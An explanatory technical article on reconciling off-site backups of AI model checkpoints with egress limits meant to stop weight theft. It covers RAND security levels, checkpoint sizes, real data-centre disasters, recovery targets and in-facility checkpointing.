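# Backing up AI model checkpoints off-site when bulk outbound transfer of weights is restricted

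## Why an off-site copy conflicts with limits on outbound data

The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers that training sets. Anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model. During training, the developer saves the model's state at intervals, and each saved state is a *checkpoint*. A checkpoint can hold the weights alone, but a *full training checkpoint* also holds what the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) needs to continue training from the same point.

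Losing a model's checkpoints is expensive. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A fire, a long outage or an attacker who encrypts the disks for ransom can make every copy in one building inaccessible at once, so the usual precaution is to keep another copy somewhere else.

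With AI weights, keeping an off-site copy conflicts with a defence against theft. Weights are large files, so a developer can make them hard to steal by setting an *egress limit*, a cap on the rate or volume of data leaving the systems that hold them. The natural place for this limit is the boundary of a *weight enclave*, the isolated part of a facility's network where the developer stores and uses the weights. Prompts and answers cross this boundary, while the weights stay inside. An off-site backup also has to cross it, and the backup is at least as large as the weights the limit is meant to keep in.

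### The same sum for the thief and the backup

The case for a cap on outbound data needs very few assumptions about the attacker. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. This holds even if the attacker has stolen passwords or has an accomplice on the staff. Ordinary use of the model can continue under the cap because text is tiny compared with weights.

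The cap still has to be tight enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt to limit uploads so that stealing a model would take prohibitively long. It adds that a limit allowing the weights to leave in 10 hours would clearly be too loose.

Take, as an illustration, a model of 1 trillion parameters, where each parameter is one weight. At 2 bytes per parameter the weights come to 2 TB. A full training checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter comes to 14 TB. Suppose the developer lets 100 GB a day out of the enclave, which averages about 9 Mbit/s. Then:

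- weights: 2,000 GB ÷ 100 GB a day = 20 days
- full training checkpoint: 14,000 GB ÷ 100 GB a day = 140 days

Twenty days is a long time for a thief to go unnoticed, especially because taking the whole allowance leaves none for the model's legitimate output. A more careful thief who takes a tenth of the allowance would need 200 days.

The same calculation applies to the backup. If it uses half the allowance and leaves the other half for ordinary traffic, sending the weights takes 40 days and sending the full checkpoint takes 280. Even with the whole allowance, the checkpoint is 140 days behind the training run by the time it has fully arrived.

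A limit of 100 GB a day is also generous next to the ones RAND has in mind. RAND sorts security into five levels according to the attackers a system can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups
- SL5: most top-priority operations of the most capable states (RAND considered this level out of reach in 2024)

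Limits on output from the weights start at SL3, where they cover only some ways of working with the weights. One option lets researchers run their own code next to the weights on a server whose total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. At SL4, a limit covers every network connection, and hardware has to enforce it, for instance through low-bandwidth cables. RAND gives 5 percent of the weights' size per year as an example, but says that setting this threshold properly needs more research. At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave a completely isolated network, including data carried out on discs and drives.

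| Outbound limit | 2 TB of weights | 14 TB full checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10 Gbit/s line | 27 minutes | about 3 hours |
| 100 GB a day (illustrative) | 20 days | 140 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND, SL5) | 40 months | about 23 years |
| 5% of weight size a year (RAND, SL4 example) | 20 years | 140 years |

(The SL5 figure looks looser than the SL4 one because it is a fixed volume and this model is fairly small. SL5 includes all the SL4 controls, so the tighter limit would still govern the network.)

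A limit on outbound data can also delay a backup more than a theft, because a thief may settle for a compressed or partial copy. For this reason, RAND advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, the thief in the illustration needs 2 days, while a full backup still takes 20.

The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought legitimate users would hardly notice them. Others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The first group has a good case when a model is answering prompts, since answers are small. But the limits clearly harm off-site backup, which is also a legitimate use, at least if the backup travels over the network.

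### A cap in use at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put limits of this kind into operation. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes the protections the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. They include more than 100 new security controls, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Most follow practices established elsewhere, but Anthropic singles out its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more unusual and experimental.

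Anthropic does not say what transfer rate its limits allow. It expects that "over time" they will become low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out before someone notices, which suggests that in May 2025 they were not yet that low. In a shorter announcement of the same protections, Anthropic explains that the cap works together with detection, because unusual bandwidth use points to a possible theft and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic also reports that imposing the limits had a side benefit, since it first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

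Anthropic presents the limits as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, if that becomes necessary. It later reported prototype environments for air-gapped work, used mostly to test how much isolation would reduce productivity. It also plans to run some of the systems that answer users' prompts in isolated environments "in the near future". For a backup, this move towards isolation matters more than the current transfer limit. A design that relies on slow transfer under today's cap could stop working when the developer lowers the cap, and an air gap would remove the network route entirely.

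### Why not exempt the backup?

If backup traffic can bypass the cap, the weights can be copied off-site in 27 minutes on a 10 Gbit/s line. An attacker who can use the bypass can steal them just as quickly.

If backups are exempt from the cap on outbound data, the boundary needs a way to distinguish them from other traffic, such as a destination address, a password or the identity of a program. An intruder who controls that identifier can send the weights out at the speed allowed for backups. The intruder may not need to touch the sending side, because changing the destination of a scheduled backup or breaking into the storage that receives it gives the same result if the data is readable. A cap without an exemption limits outbound transfer no matter how much of the enclave the intruder controls. With the exemption, the safety of the weights depends on the backup software, its credentials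 and the people who administer it. The cap is meant to protect the weights when ordinary controls like these fail.

Narrowing the exemption provides limited protection. If the developer opens the fast line for only one hour each week, that is still long enough to send 4.5 TB at 10 Gbit/s, more than twice the size of the weights. An intruder already inside the enclave could wait for that hour and copy out all the weights.

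A backup that stays under the cap and runs for months avoids the bulk path, but it makes theft harder to detect. If the link runs at its limit every day, a thief can replace part of the backup traffic with their own transfer without raising the total. Defenders would then have to notice that the backup is falling behind or inspect the contents of the stream. A standing exemption for terabytes of weights would instead add a large exception to security controls, and Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its continuing tasks.

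### What the published guidance says about copies

RAND's 2024 report recommends keeping few copies of the weights. From SL3 on, weights should be stored in a small number of centrally managed locations, and employees should not be able to copy them freely. The locations may include separate copies for training, research and production. Deliberately copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, needs approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. RAND would give no more than 20 people the ability to make copies. RAND reasons that one weakly guarded copy undoes the protection of all the others.

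None of this forbids a backup. A developer could treat the off-site copy as one of the approved locations and put it through the same procedure. But at SL5 the rules become hard to reconcile with recovery:

- Media leaving the isolated network may hold at most a hundredth of the weights' size, so 20 GB each for the illustrative model, and the 50 GB monthly total still applies.
- The only exception for the weights themselves is a special tamper-resistant device, which RAND models on the hardware security module (a device that uses cryptographic keys without letting them out). RAND knew of no existing device of this kind for AI models.
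- Keys must be irrecoverable. If someone loses the key, the data "are lost forever".
- Security of the weights takes strong priority over keeping the system available.

The explanation is probably the scope of RAND's 2024 study. RAND limited the study to theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and described availability as important but out of scope. The study's SL1 benchmark does include "backup and recovery tools", but these are meant to help IT staff remove compromised devices and accounts quickly, not to preserve a model.

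A separate list of AI security controls from RAND includes one for backups, MW.BR-1: "Regularly back up model weights and store them in secure locations." The same table calls for isolating weight storage from external access and restricting the network transfer of weights, but it doesn't explain how a regular backup should get past the isolation. It justifies MW.BR-1 on the grounds that backups help prevent theft and replication of the model and ensure recovery after a compromise. The claim about recovery is right, but the claim about theft and replication is hard to defend, since another copy of the model gives a thief another place to steal it from.

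A developer who follows all of RAND's advice should keep few copies of the weights, back them up regularly, and isolate them. A backup system can be designed to do all three, but the SL5 figures allow almost no leeway in the design.

The most detailed design so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, security specialists and data-centre operators to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released in March as a preliminary draft, version 0.1, describes an air-gapped network containing one or more weight enclaves, each inside a single physical facility. Hardware caps the outbound flow from each enclave, so that the limit holds even when other defences fail and nobody notices the attack. Developers set the limit themselves, based on the size of the model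 and the attackers they expect.

Thiergart and colleagues write in the draft that the method assumes the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and that a developer needs other controls where this is false. An off-site backup is a required output as large as the model, or seven times larger if it is the full checkpoint in the illustration, so the cap alone is not sufficient. The draft's suggestions for saving bandwidth do not help either, because the whole backup has to be sent off-site. Those suggestions are to move systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or to process results there and send out only the useful part, such as an answer without the model's intermediate reasoning.

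For transfers above the cap, the draft prescribes encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards". RAND's 2024 benchmark, by contrast, would not let any ordinary drive large enough to hold the weights leave the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues discuss such transfers mainly because of training spread over several sites, but the rule applies equally well to backups. Anyone claiming "SL5" for a backup on drives should say which of the two documents they mean.

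The draft does not tell a developer how to run that backup. It is an overlay, a set of additions to an existing catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The overlay covers ten of NIST's control families, including access control, personnel security and communications protection. It does not include contingency planning or media protection, the families where one would look for backup sites and the handling of drives. This is not a decision against backups, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, counts availability among its security objectives, and for most other controls refers to existing high-security baselines that later versions will map in detail. However, those baselines were not written for a site where the main defence is the difficulty of moving data out.

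NIST's catalogue contains controls on both sides of the conflict. Two contingency-planning controls, CP-6 and CP-9, cover alternate storage sites and system backup. SC-7(10), a control in the communications family that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, requires an organisation to "prevent the exfiltration of information" and to test regularly whether exfiltration is possible. NIST's suggested techniques include disconnecting external network interfaces except when explicitly needed and monitoring for departures from the expected volume and type of traffic.

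Off-site backups and controls against exfiltration are compatible in principle, because exfiltration is an unauthorised transfer and the owner of the weights authorises the backup. A company with a payroll database can easily do both by encrypting the backup, sending it through the firewall, and relying on access rules and monitoring to stop anyone else from sending the data out. For model weights, however, the last line of defence is a hardware cap on how much data can leave. Because the cap applies equally to the owner and a thief, an intruder cannot get around it through persuasion or hacking, but the owner cannot get a backup through either.

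### The available arrangements

A developer can combine several responses. The first is to send nothing out and keep redundant copies inside the enclave, so that losing a disk, a rack or perhaps a whole room does not destroy the model. This works within the cap but does not protect against the loss of the entire site. A second is to encrypt the off-site copy and hold the keys elsewhere, so that anyone who intercepts the copy cannot use it. The developer still has to move terabytes of data, however, and could lose the keys. A third is to move the data on physical media under guard, which avoids the network cap but requires the developer to keep control of the media. The copy could also be kept at a second site with the same protection as the first, although the draft SL5 Standard forbids direct network links between enclaves, so the data would have to get there another way. Finally, the developer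 can send less data, for instance only the weights or only what has changed since the last copy, to try to fit within the cap.

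## Deciding what must survive and how much loss is acceptable

In the illustrative case, the full training checkpoint is seven times the size of the weights, so a developer can make the off-site copy much easier to move by copying only the weights. Whether that is wise depends on what the other 12 TB are for.

### Where the 14 bytes come from

Developers usually train large models in mixed precision: the chips do most of the arithmetic on 2-byte numbers, which is faster, while the optimizer keeps more exact figures alongside. It works from gradients, which tell it how a small change in each weight would change the model's error. For every parameter, the checkpoint holds:

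- 2 bytes for the weight in the form that runs the model
- 4 bytes for the same weight at full precision
- 4 bytes for a running average of recent gradients
- 4 bytes for a running average of their squares

For 1 trillion parameters this gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 TB.

Training keeps a full-precision, 4-byte copy of the weights because rounding in a 2-byte format can erase small updates. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If a training step moves a weight from 1 to 1.001, rounding puts it back to 1, and it would still be 1 after a thousand such steps. The 4-byte copy adds up these small changes until they are large enough to change the 2-byte weight.

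The two averages belong to Adam, a very widely used optimizer. For each weight, with gradient g, Adam computes (leaving out some small corrections):

- m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- change in the weight = −η × m/√v

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the overall step size, and β₁ and β₂ are numbers just below 1 that set how quickly old gradients fade. The average m smooths out noise between batches of training data. Dividing by √v adjusts each weight's step for the usual size of its gradients.

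The checkpoint can omit the gradients, which take up memory during training, because the next step recomputes them. It can also omit the 2-byte weights, since rounding the 4-byte copy reproduces them, and this would reduce the total to 12 TB. Some developers store the averages in fewer bytes, so 14 bytes is a first estimate, and anyone designing a real backup should measure the files.

### If only the 2 TB survive

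For a finished model, the 2 TB are enough to answer users' prompts and fine-tune the model for new tasks. The developer can also resume an unfinished training run from them, but loses the extra precision and the averages.

The lost precision is small, at most about 0.4 percent of each weight in bfloat16. Losing the averages matters more, because Adam must restart them from zero. On the first step, m and √v both come from the same gradient, so their ratio after Adam's bias correction is plus or minus 1. Every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, even if its gradient is mostly noise. To avoid damage, a developer would restart with a very low learning rate and raise it gradually.

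The time needed to rebuild the averages depends on how far back they reach. At the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, they mostly reflect the last 10 and the last 1,000 steps. At 10 seconds per step, 1,000 steps take less than three hours, so 8 of the 14 TB mostly reflect a few hours of recent training. Rebuilding them might take a day or so of cautious running, which looks like a small burden compared with moving another 12 TB out of the enclave. This estimate is untested, though. The restarted run will not follow the same path as the original and could get worse for a while, so the developer should try such a restart on a smaller model before relying on it.

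### The small files

The weights are useless without several much smaller things:

- **Model code:** the program that says how the weights fit together and what to compute with them.
- **Tokenizer:** the table that turns text into the numbers the model takes as input. With the wrong table, the model produces nonsense.
- **Configuration:** the number and size of layers, the learning-rate schedule, the current step, the software versions, and how the run divided the model among its chips.
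- **Data position:** a record of which training documents the run has already used, and in what order. Without it, the resumed run repeats some documents and skips others.
- **Random states:** the internal state of each random number generator. Losing these rarely harms the model, but the developer can no longer reproduce the run exactly, which makes it harder to check that a restore has worked.

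These should come to a few gigabytes at most, so the developer can send out a fresh copy every day within the illustrative limit of 100 GB. The training data is far larger. Twenty trillion tokens (the word fragments that a tokenizer produces) at 4 bytes each take up 80 TB, more than five full checkpoints. But the developer can keep a second copy outside the enclave before sending the data in, so the outbound limit doesn't apply. This copy has to be the filtered and shuffled version that the run reads, or the data position will refer to the wrong documents.

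### How real data centres lost their data

Data centres keep large batteries to bridge power cuts, and several of the worst fires began near them. On the night of 9 to 10 March 2021, fire broke out in the battery and power-supply rooms of SBG2, a building in Strasbourg run by the French cloud company OVHcloud. The official investigation, BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), found that batteries and a power converter had caught fire at almost the same time but did not establish why. The rooms had fire detectors but no automatic extinguishing system. Firefighters arrived 24 minutes after the alarm and did not put the fire out until 10 in the morning. It destroyed all of SBG2 and four of the twelve rooms in the neighbouring SBG1.

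After the fire at OVHcloud's Strasbourg site, what customers could recover depended on where their backups were. OVHcloud's *Status and backup by service in our Strasbourg data centers (SBG)* lists the servers in SBG2 as unrecoverable, while the optional backups that customers had set up in Roubaix (RBX) survived. Backups that OVHcloud kept locally in SBG2 burned with the originals. The trade publication DCD reports that two customers who had paid extra for a backup found out after the fire that it was in the same data centre. A court in Lille awarded them a total of €250,000, and OVHcloud appealed.

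Spreading data over two buildings on the site did not save it either. OVHcloud's archive service had 32 percent of its storage in SBG2 and 68 percent in SBG3, which remained standing, yet the company lists the whole archive as unrecoverable. It gives no reason, but probably the system had split files into pieces across both buildings and the fire destroyed too many pieces for the rest to be usable.

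Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts more distance between its copies. Each AWS region has at least three availability zones (AZs), which are physically separate groups of data centres, all within 100 kilometres of each other according to Fortune (2026). In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike close to a facility in Bahrain damaged it. In April, disruption to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. AWS gave up on the missing data in September, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It could not restore anything that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", in a statement quoted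 in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

Most AWS customers recovered. AWS began advising those in Bahrain to move after the first zone failed in March, which gave them a few weeks' warning, and most moved before the second zone failed. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that at the end of April, AWS was still telling customers in the UAE to move whatever they could reach and restore the rest from remote backups.

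A developer with an outbound limit could not have evacuated a full checkpoint in that time. Even if the network had stayed up from the start of March to the end of April, about 60 days at 100 GB a day would have moved 6 TB, enough for the weights and the small files but less than half of the full checkpoint. If hardware enforces the limit, lifting it in an emergency means sending someone to rewire a damaged building in a war zone. A remote override would be easier, but an intruder could use it too.

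Distance alone would not have protected UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. In May 2024, Google's cloud service deleted one of the fund's private clouds, causing an outage that iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* puts at nine days. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google's staff had left one field blank when they set up the environment in early 2023. The system defaulted to a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended, without notifying the customer.

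Reports differ somewhat on which copies failed and which survived. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* quotes a joint statement from soon after the incident, in which UniSuper and Google Cloud said the deletion had reached both geographies where UniSuper had its environment, and UniSuper said backups with another provider had limited the loss. Google Cloud later described two zones in a single region, and attributed the quick recovery to backups in its own storage service in that region, together with third-party backup software. In both versions, one deletion removed the environment in both places, and the surviving copies were in systems it did not reach. An off-site checkpoint therefore needs to be in a separate building and under separate accounts, preferably with separate administrators.

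South Korea's government lost 858 TB of data because nobody had made a second copy. On 26 September 2025, workers at the Daejeon centre of the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which hosts government systems, were moving lithium batteries as a fire precaution when a fire broke out. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), state auditors found that the contractors had subcontracted the work to firms that lacked the required registration and did not fully cut the power first. The auditors presume that sparks between two battery racks started the fire. It destroyed 96 systems, and NIRS shut down 551 more to protect them from the heat.

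Only one of the 96 systems had no backed-up data, BEST Magazine reports. It was the G-Drive, a shared drive that 125,000 officials used for their work files. In The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*, a ministry official described it as "large-capacity, low-performance storage" that, unlike the other systems, had no backup. The ministry believes that final reports survive, because officials also stored documents for approval in a separate system. Optimizer data is also large and rarely read, so a developer could easily leave it out of a backup for the same reason. That may well be the right choice for a checkpoint, but the developer should first work out the consequences of losing the data.

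Five months before the Daejeon fire, an official turned fire agency inspectors away from the building because the server rooms were a security zone, The Korea Times reports in *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). A weight enclave keeps visitors out for much the same reason, so stronger security against theft could leave it less protected against fire unless the developer arranges cleared access for inspectors.

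A fire in only part of a building can put data at risk. In June 2026, a fire in New Delhi that local fire authorities traced to lithium batteries affected only one data hall. Tata Communications, which owns the facility jointly with Singapore's ST Telemedia, said it had restored every customer who had subscribed to its recovery and backup services. NDTV's *Tata Delhi Data Centre Fire Causes "Extensive Damage", Google Ops Hit* reports that one client, which had no working way to restore its data, still fears losing 20 years of business records.

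### Recovery targets for each kind of checkpoint

Backup designers work with two targets. The *recovery point* is how much recent work the developer is willing to lose, measured as the age of the newest usable copy. The *recovery time* is how long it can take, at most, to get the model running or training again after a loss.

Meeting the recovery point does not guarantee meeting the recovery time. NIRS had copies of data for 95 of its 96 destroyed systems, but full service took 95 days to return. Restoring service from copied data requires working servers, and The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that critical systems had no standby servers. The auditors also found that the service's manual contained no target recovery times. Staff began with the most heavily damaged computer rooms, regardless of how important the systems in them were. Financial News reports that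 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore, and ten of those took more than four.

A developer can avoid this by setting targets for each class of checkpoint beforehand. The figures below are illustrative:

| Checkpoint | What goes off-site | Recovery point | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final released model | 2 TB of weights, small files | No loss | 2 days |
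| Current training state | 14 TB full checkpoint, small files | 7 days | 14 days |
| Intermediate saves | 2 TB each, for a selected few | 30 days | No fixed target |

The released model is the easiest to protect because its weights no longer change, so one good copy stays current for as long as the model is in use. The developer can send that copy before the release and delay the launch until it arrives safely. Because users are waiting, recovery has to be fast, which requires suitable chips to be available elsewhere. If the developer expects to train the model further, its last full checkpoint is also worth keeping.

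The current training state changes with every step, so any copy is immediately out of date. Copying 14 TB off-site every week needs 2 TB a day of outbound capacity, 20 times the illustrative limit. Weekly copies of the weights alone need 286 GB a day, still almost three times the limit. Checkpoints saved for recovery from ordinary machine failures are much more frequent, but they can stay inside the facility. A recovery time of 14 days is optimistic unless the developer has already reserved chips at another site, because a disaster that destroys the checkpoint probably destroys the training cluster too.

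Intermediate saves are older states of the same run. Researchers use them to study how a model developed, and engineers go back to them when they discover that bad data or a fault has been damaging the run for weeks. The newest copy is then damaged too, so the engineers need one from before the problem began. But a developer who sent every weekly checkpoint off-site and kept them all would have 728 TB there after a year, including 52 sets of weights that could be stolen. RAND advises keeping few copies, which is a reason to send only a handful and delete the older ones on a schedule.

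### What an old copy costs

Suppose a training run costs $2 million a day. With a weekly off-site copy, a disaster just before the next copy destroys seven days of work, or $14 million of compute. The average loss would be $7 million.

This assumes that each copy is safe off-site the moment the developer makes it. A copy that is still in transit, or waiting in the same building for collection, doesn't count. The greatest possible age of the newest usable copy is the interval between copies plus the time each one takes to arrive:

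| Arrangement | Greatest age of newest copy | Compute at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint every 4 days, 3 days in transit | 7 days | $14 million |
| Full checkpoint every week, 3 days in transit | 10 days | $20 million |
| Full checkpoint every 30 days, 3 days in transit | 33 days | $66 million |
| Weights only, over the network at 100 GB a day | 40 days | $80 million |
| Full checkpoint, over the network at 100 GB a day | 280 days | The whole run |

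The network rows assume that the backup uses the entire allowance and that each transfer begins when the previous one ends. A 100-day, $200 million run would finish before its first full checkpoint arrived. If transport takes three days, the developer has to send a copy every four days to meet the 7-day recovery point.

The developer loses time as well as compute. If finding new chips takes 14 days and the newest copy is 10 days old, the run finishes 24 days late, and the developer also loses whatever the model would have earned in that time. Such indirect costs can be much larger than the direct damage. The Korea Times reports that NIRS first put the damage from its fire at 59.7 billion won, while the auditors put it at 351.1 billion, almost six times as much, after including the costs to society.

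### Weighing a site disaster against theft

An off-site copy reduces the loss from a disaster and gives thieves another target. Leaving aside the cost of storage and transport, it is worth having if

p × (loss without the copy − loss with it) > q × L

where p is the yearly chance of losing the site, q is the extra yearly chance of theft that the copy creates, and L is the cost of a theft.

The left side is fairly easy to estimate. Near the end of the $200 million run, a site disaster costs $200 million of compute if there is no off-site copy. With a weekly copy that takes three days to arrive, it costs $20 million, so the copy saves $180 million. If such a disaster happens at a given site once in 1,000 years, the expected saving is $180,000 a year. If it happens once in 100 years, the expected saving is $1.8 million a year. Counting delay and lost revenue would raise both figures.

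The documented cases don't settle which value of p to use. OVHcloud lost one of 32 data centres in 2021, and AWS lost an entire region, out of 39, in 2026, but calculating a rate also requires counting the sites and years in which nothing happened. War risk also varies enormously by location, and it isn't confined to the Gulf. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports a drone strike on a site in Vladimir. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports a rising count, but with so many new data centres opening, that does not show that any one site has become more dangerous.

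The right side is much harder to estimate. The compute lost in a disaster is limited to roughly what retraining would take, but the harm from a theft has no similar limit. The owner cannot take the weights back or switch off the thief's copy. A competitor might use them to save years of work, which would be a commercial loss for the developer. A criminal group or a hostile state might use them for cyberattacks or weapons research, and most of that harm would fall on people who have no say in the developer's backup policy. A developer who counts only its own losses will therefore set L too low.

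Estimating q is no easier. Nobody has a good record of past thefts, since a careful thief leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. Unlike a fire, a thief will look for the weakest copy, so the risk depends on how secure the off-site copy is compared with every other way to get the weights.

The same calculation can show how safe the copy would have to be. If a theft would cost $10 billion and the site faces a disaster once in 1,000 years, the weekly copy breaks even when it adds a yearly theft risk of about 1 in 55,000. At one disaster in 100 years, the threshold is about 1 in 5,500. No developer could show from experience that a courier or storage site meets either figure. The case for copying the released model is stronger, because one shipment protects it for as long as it is in use, while weekly copies of the training state give a thief 52 shipments a year to target.

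## Keeping copies inside the secured facility

Copies inside the weight enclave need no outbound transfer, and the guards and locks that protect the original also protect them. Most failures, such as a broken chip, a crashed machine or a rack losing power, are much smaller than the loss of a whole site. A copy in the next rack or room is enough to recover from these, and training can resume much faster than it would from a copy in another city.

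### How often training breaks down

The usual reference for interruptions in large training runs is Meta's 2024 run for Llama 3. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run used 16,384 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused 78 percent of them. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time training.

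Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days in late 2025, or about one every three days, on a much smaller cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The rates per GPU are fairly close, with one interruption for every 2,100 days of GPU time on Llama 3's cluster and one failure for every 1,600 on Lablup's. The two counts use different definitions of failure, so this comparison is rough.

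Larger clusters fail more often. At the interruption rate per GPU seen in Llama 3's training, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every half hour. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) assumes an interruption every 18 minutes. If each one stops the whole cluster for 10 minutes, the cluster trains for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent of the time. The paper proposes letting the healthy groups of machines keep training while one group recovers, and calculates that this would raise the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

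The amount of time lost to a failure depends a lot on how quickly the software finds the faulty machine and restarts the run. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs that had 175 incidents, including 20 restarts the engineers chose to make. The run still spent up to 97 percent of its time training. Most kinds of fault took less than two minutes on average to resolve once the software had located them. The main exception was a calculation that had stopped producing valid numbers, which took 71 minutes.

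Lablup's figures are less impressive, with a median downtime of 1.9 hours when software retried automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted the run by hand. But Lablup had only 12 series of automatic retries to analyse, and only four of them got training running again.

### Copies in the memory of other machines

The fastest place to save a checkpoint is the main memory of the machines that contain the GPUs. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a method in which each GPU copies its share of the training state into its own machine's memory, which takes a few seconds, and then resumes training. A background program then sends the data to shared storage.

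If a machine breaks, the contents of its memory are lost, so the checkpoint also has to be in another machine's memory. Wang, Jia and colleagues built an early system of this kind in *Gemini* (2023), which saved a checkpoint at every training step without slowing the run. Google used a similar method to train its Gemini models, which share only a name with that system. According to Google's report on the models, also titled *Gemini* (2023), recovering from intact copies in memory helped raise the share of time spent on useful training from 85 to 97 percent in the largest run.

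Saving at every step now delays training very little. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, Wan and colleagues' system paused training for at most 0.04 seconds per save, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a conventional save.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, match each place of storage to a type of failure:

- **Software crash:** the machine still works, so the run restarts from the copy in its own memory.
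- **Machine failure:** a neighbouring machine still has a copy in its memory.
- **Rack failure:** both machines go down together, so the run has to restart from storage outside the rack.

Putting the neighbour in a different rack would also protect against the third case, but Han and colleagues keep it in the same rack because machines fail far more often than racks and copying within a rack is faster. Wan and colleagues instead keep each backup outside the group of machines it came from, because their software removes the whole group when it can't tell which machine is faulty.

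The illustrative 14 TB checkpoint would fit easily in memory. Each of 60 machines would hold 233 GB, or 467 GB if it also held its neighbour's share. Lablup's machines have about 2,200 GB each, although training needs some of that.

Han and colleagues tested their system on only 16 GPUs, so the recovery times they report may not hold on larger clusters. Some problems appear only at scale. Lablup's cluster showed a storage bottleneck with 60 machines that had not appeared in tests with two to four.

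Backups held in memory are lost when the power fails, and copies that are only seconds old can all contain the same mistake. Google expected silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, to affect training every week or two. If the wrong result gets into the training state, the next save copies it to every machine. The developer therefore also needs some older checkpoints on disk.

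### How often to save to shared storage

Shared storage is slower than memory but much faster than an outbound link. Lablup's cluster wrote checkpoints at an average of about 40 GB per second and read them back at about 150 GB per second. At those speeds, the 14 TB checkpoint would take about six minutes to write and a minute and a half to read, compared with 140 days to send out under the illustrative outbound limit.

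Frequent saves take time away from training, while infrequent ones mean repeating more work after a failure. The standard compromise is the Young–Daly interval. Let C be the time that training stops for each save, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Then:

- saving takes up C/T of the time
- a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work once every M, which is T/(2M) of the time

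The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM)

With a save time of 1 minute and a failure every 3 hours, T = √(2 × 1 × 180) ≈ 19 minutes. The run then loses about 5 percent of its time to saving and another 5 percent to repeating lost work. Finding the fault and restarting take additional time.

If failures come every 18 minutes instead, the best interval between saves falls to 6 minutes and the run loses a third of its time. Large clusters therefore need saves that barely interrupt training. If each save pauses training for 0.04 seconds and failures come every 3 hours, the best interval is about 29 seconds and the run loses less than 0.3 percent of its time.

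C includes only the time that training is paused. A six-minute background write doesn't count, as long as it finishes before the next one starts. The developer can also use a different interval for each storage location. For example, if a rack fails once every 30 days and a save to shared storage pauses training for 1 minute, the formula gives an interval of about 5 hours. Copies in memory can cover the more frequent failures between those saves.

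### Erasure coding

Shared storage consists of many drives, and some will fail. The simplest protection is to keep several full copies. *Erasure coding* also protects against drive failure but takes less space. It splits the data into fragments and adds redundant ones, so the data can be rebuilt from a subset of them.

Suppose two drives hold the numbers 3 and 5, and a third holds their sum, 8. If the drive with the 5 fails, 8 − 3 recovers it. Surviving more than one loss requires more than a simple sum. Any two points on a straight line are enough to redraw it and read off the others. In the same way, ten numbers fix a curve (a polynomial of degree at most 9), and any ten points on that curve recover all ten numbers. The storage system can therefore store 14 points and lose any four of them without losing data.

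The 14 TB checkpoint becomes ten data fragments and four parity fragments of 1.4 TB each. Together they take up 19.6 TB, and the checkpoint survives the loss of any four fragments. Three full copies take up 42 TB and are only certain to survive the loss of any two drives.

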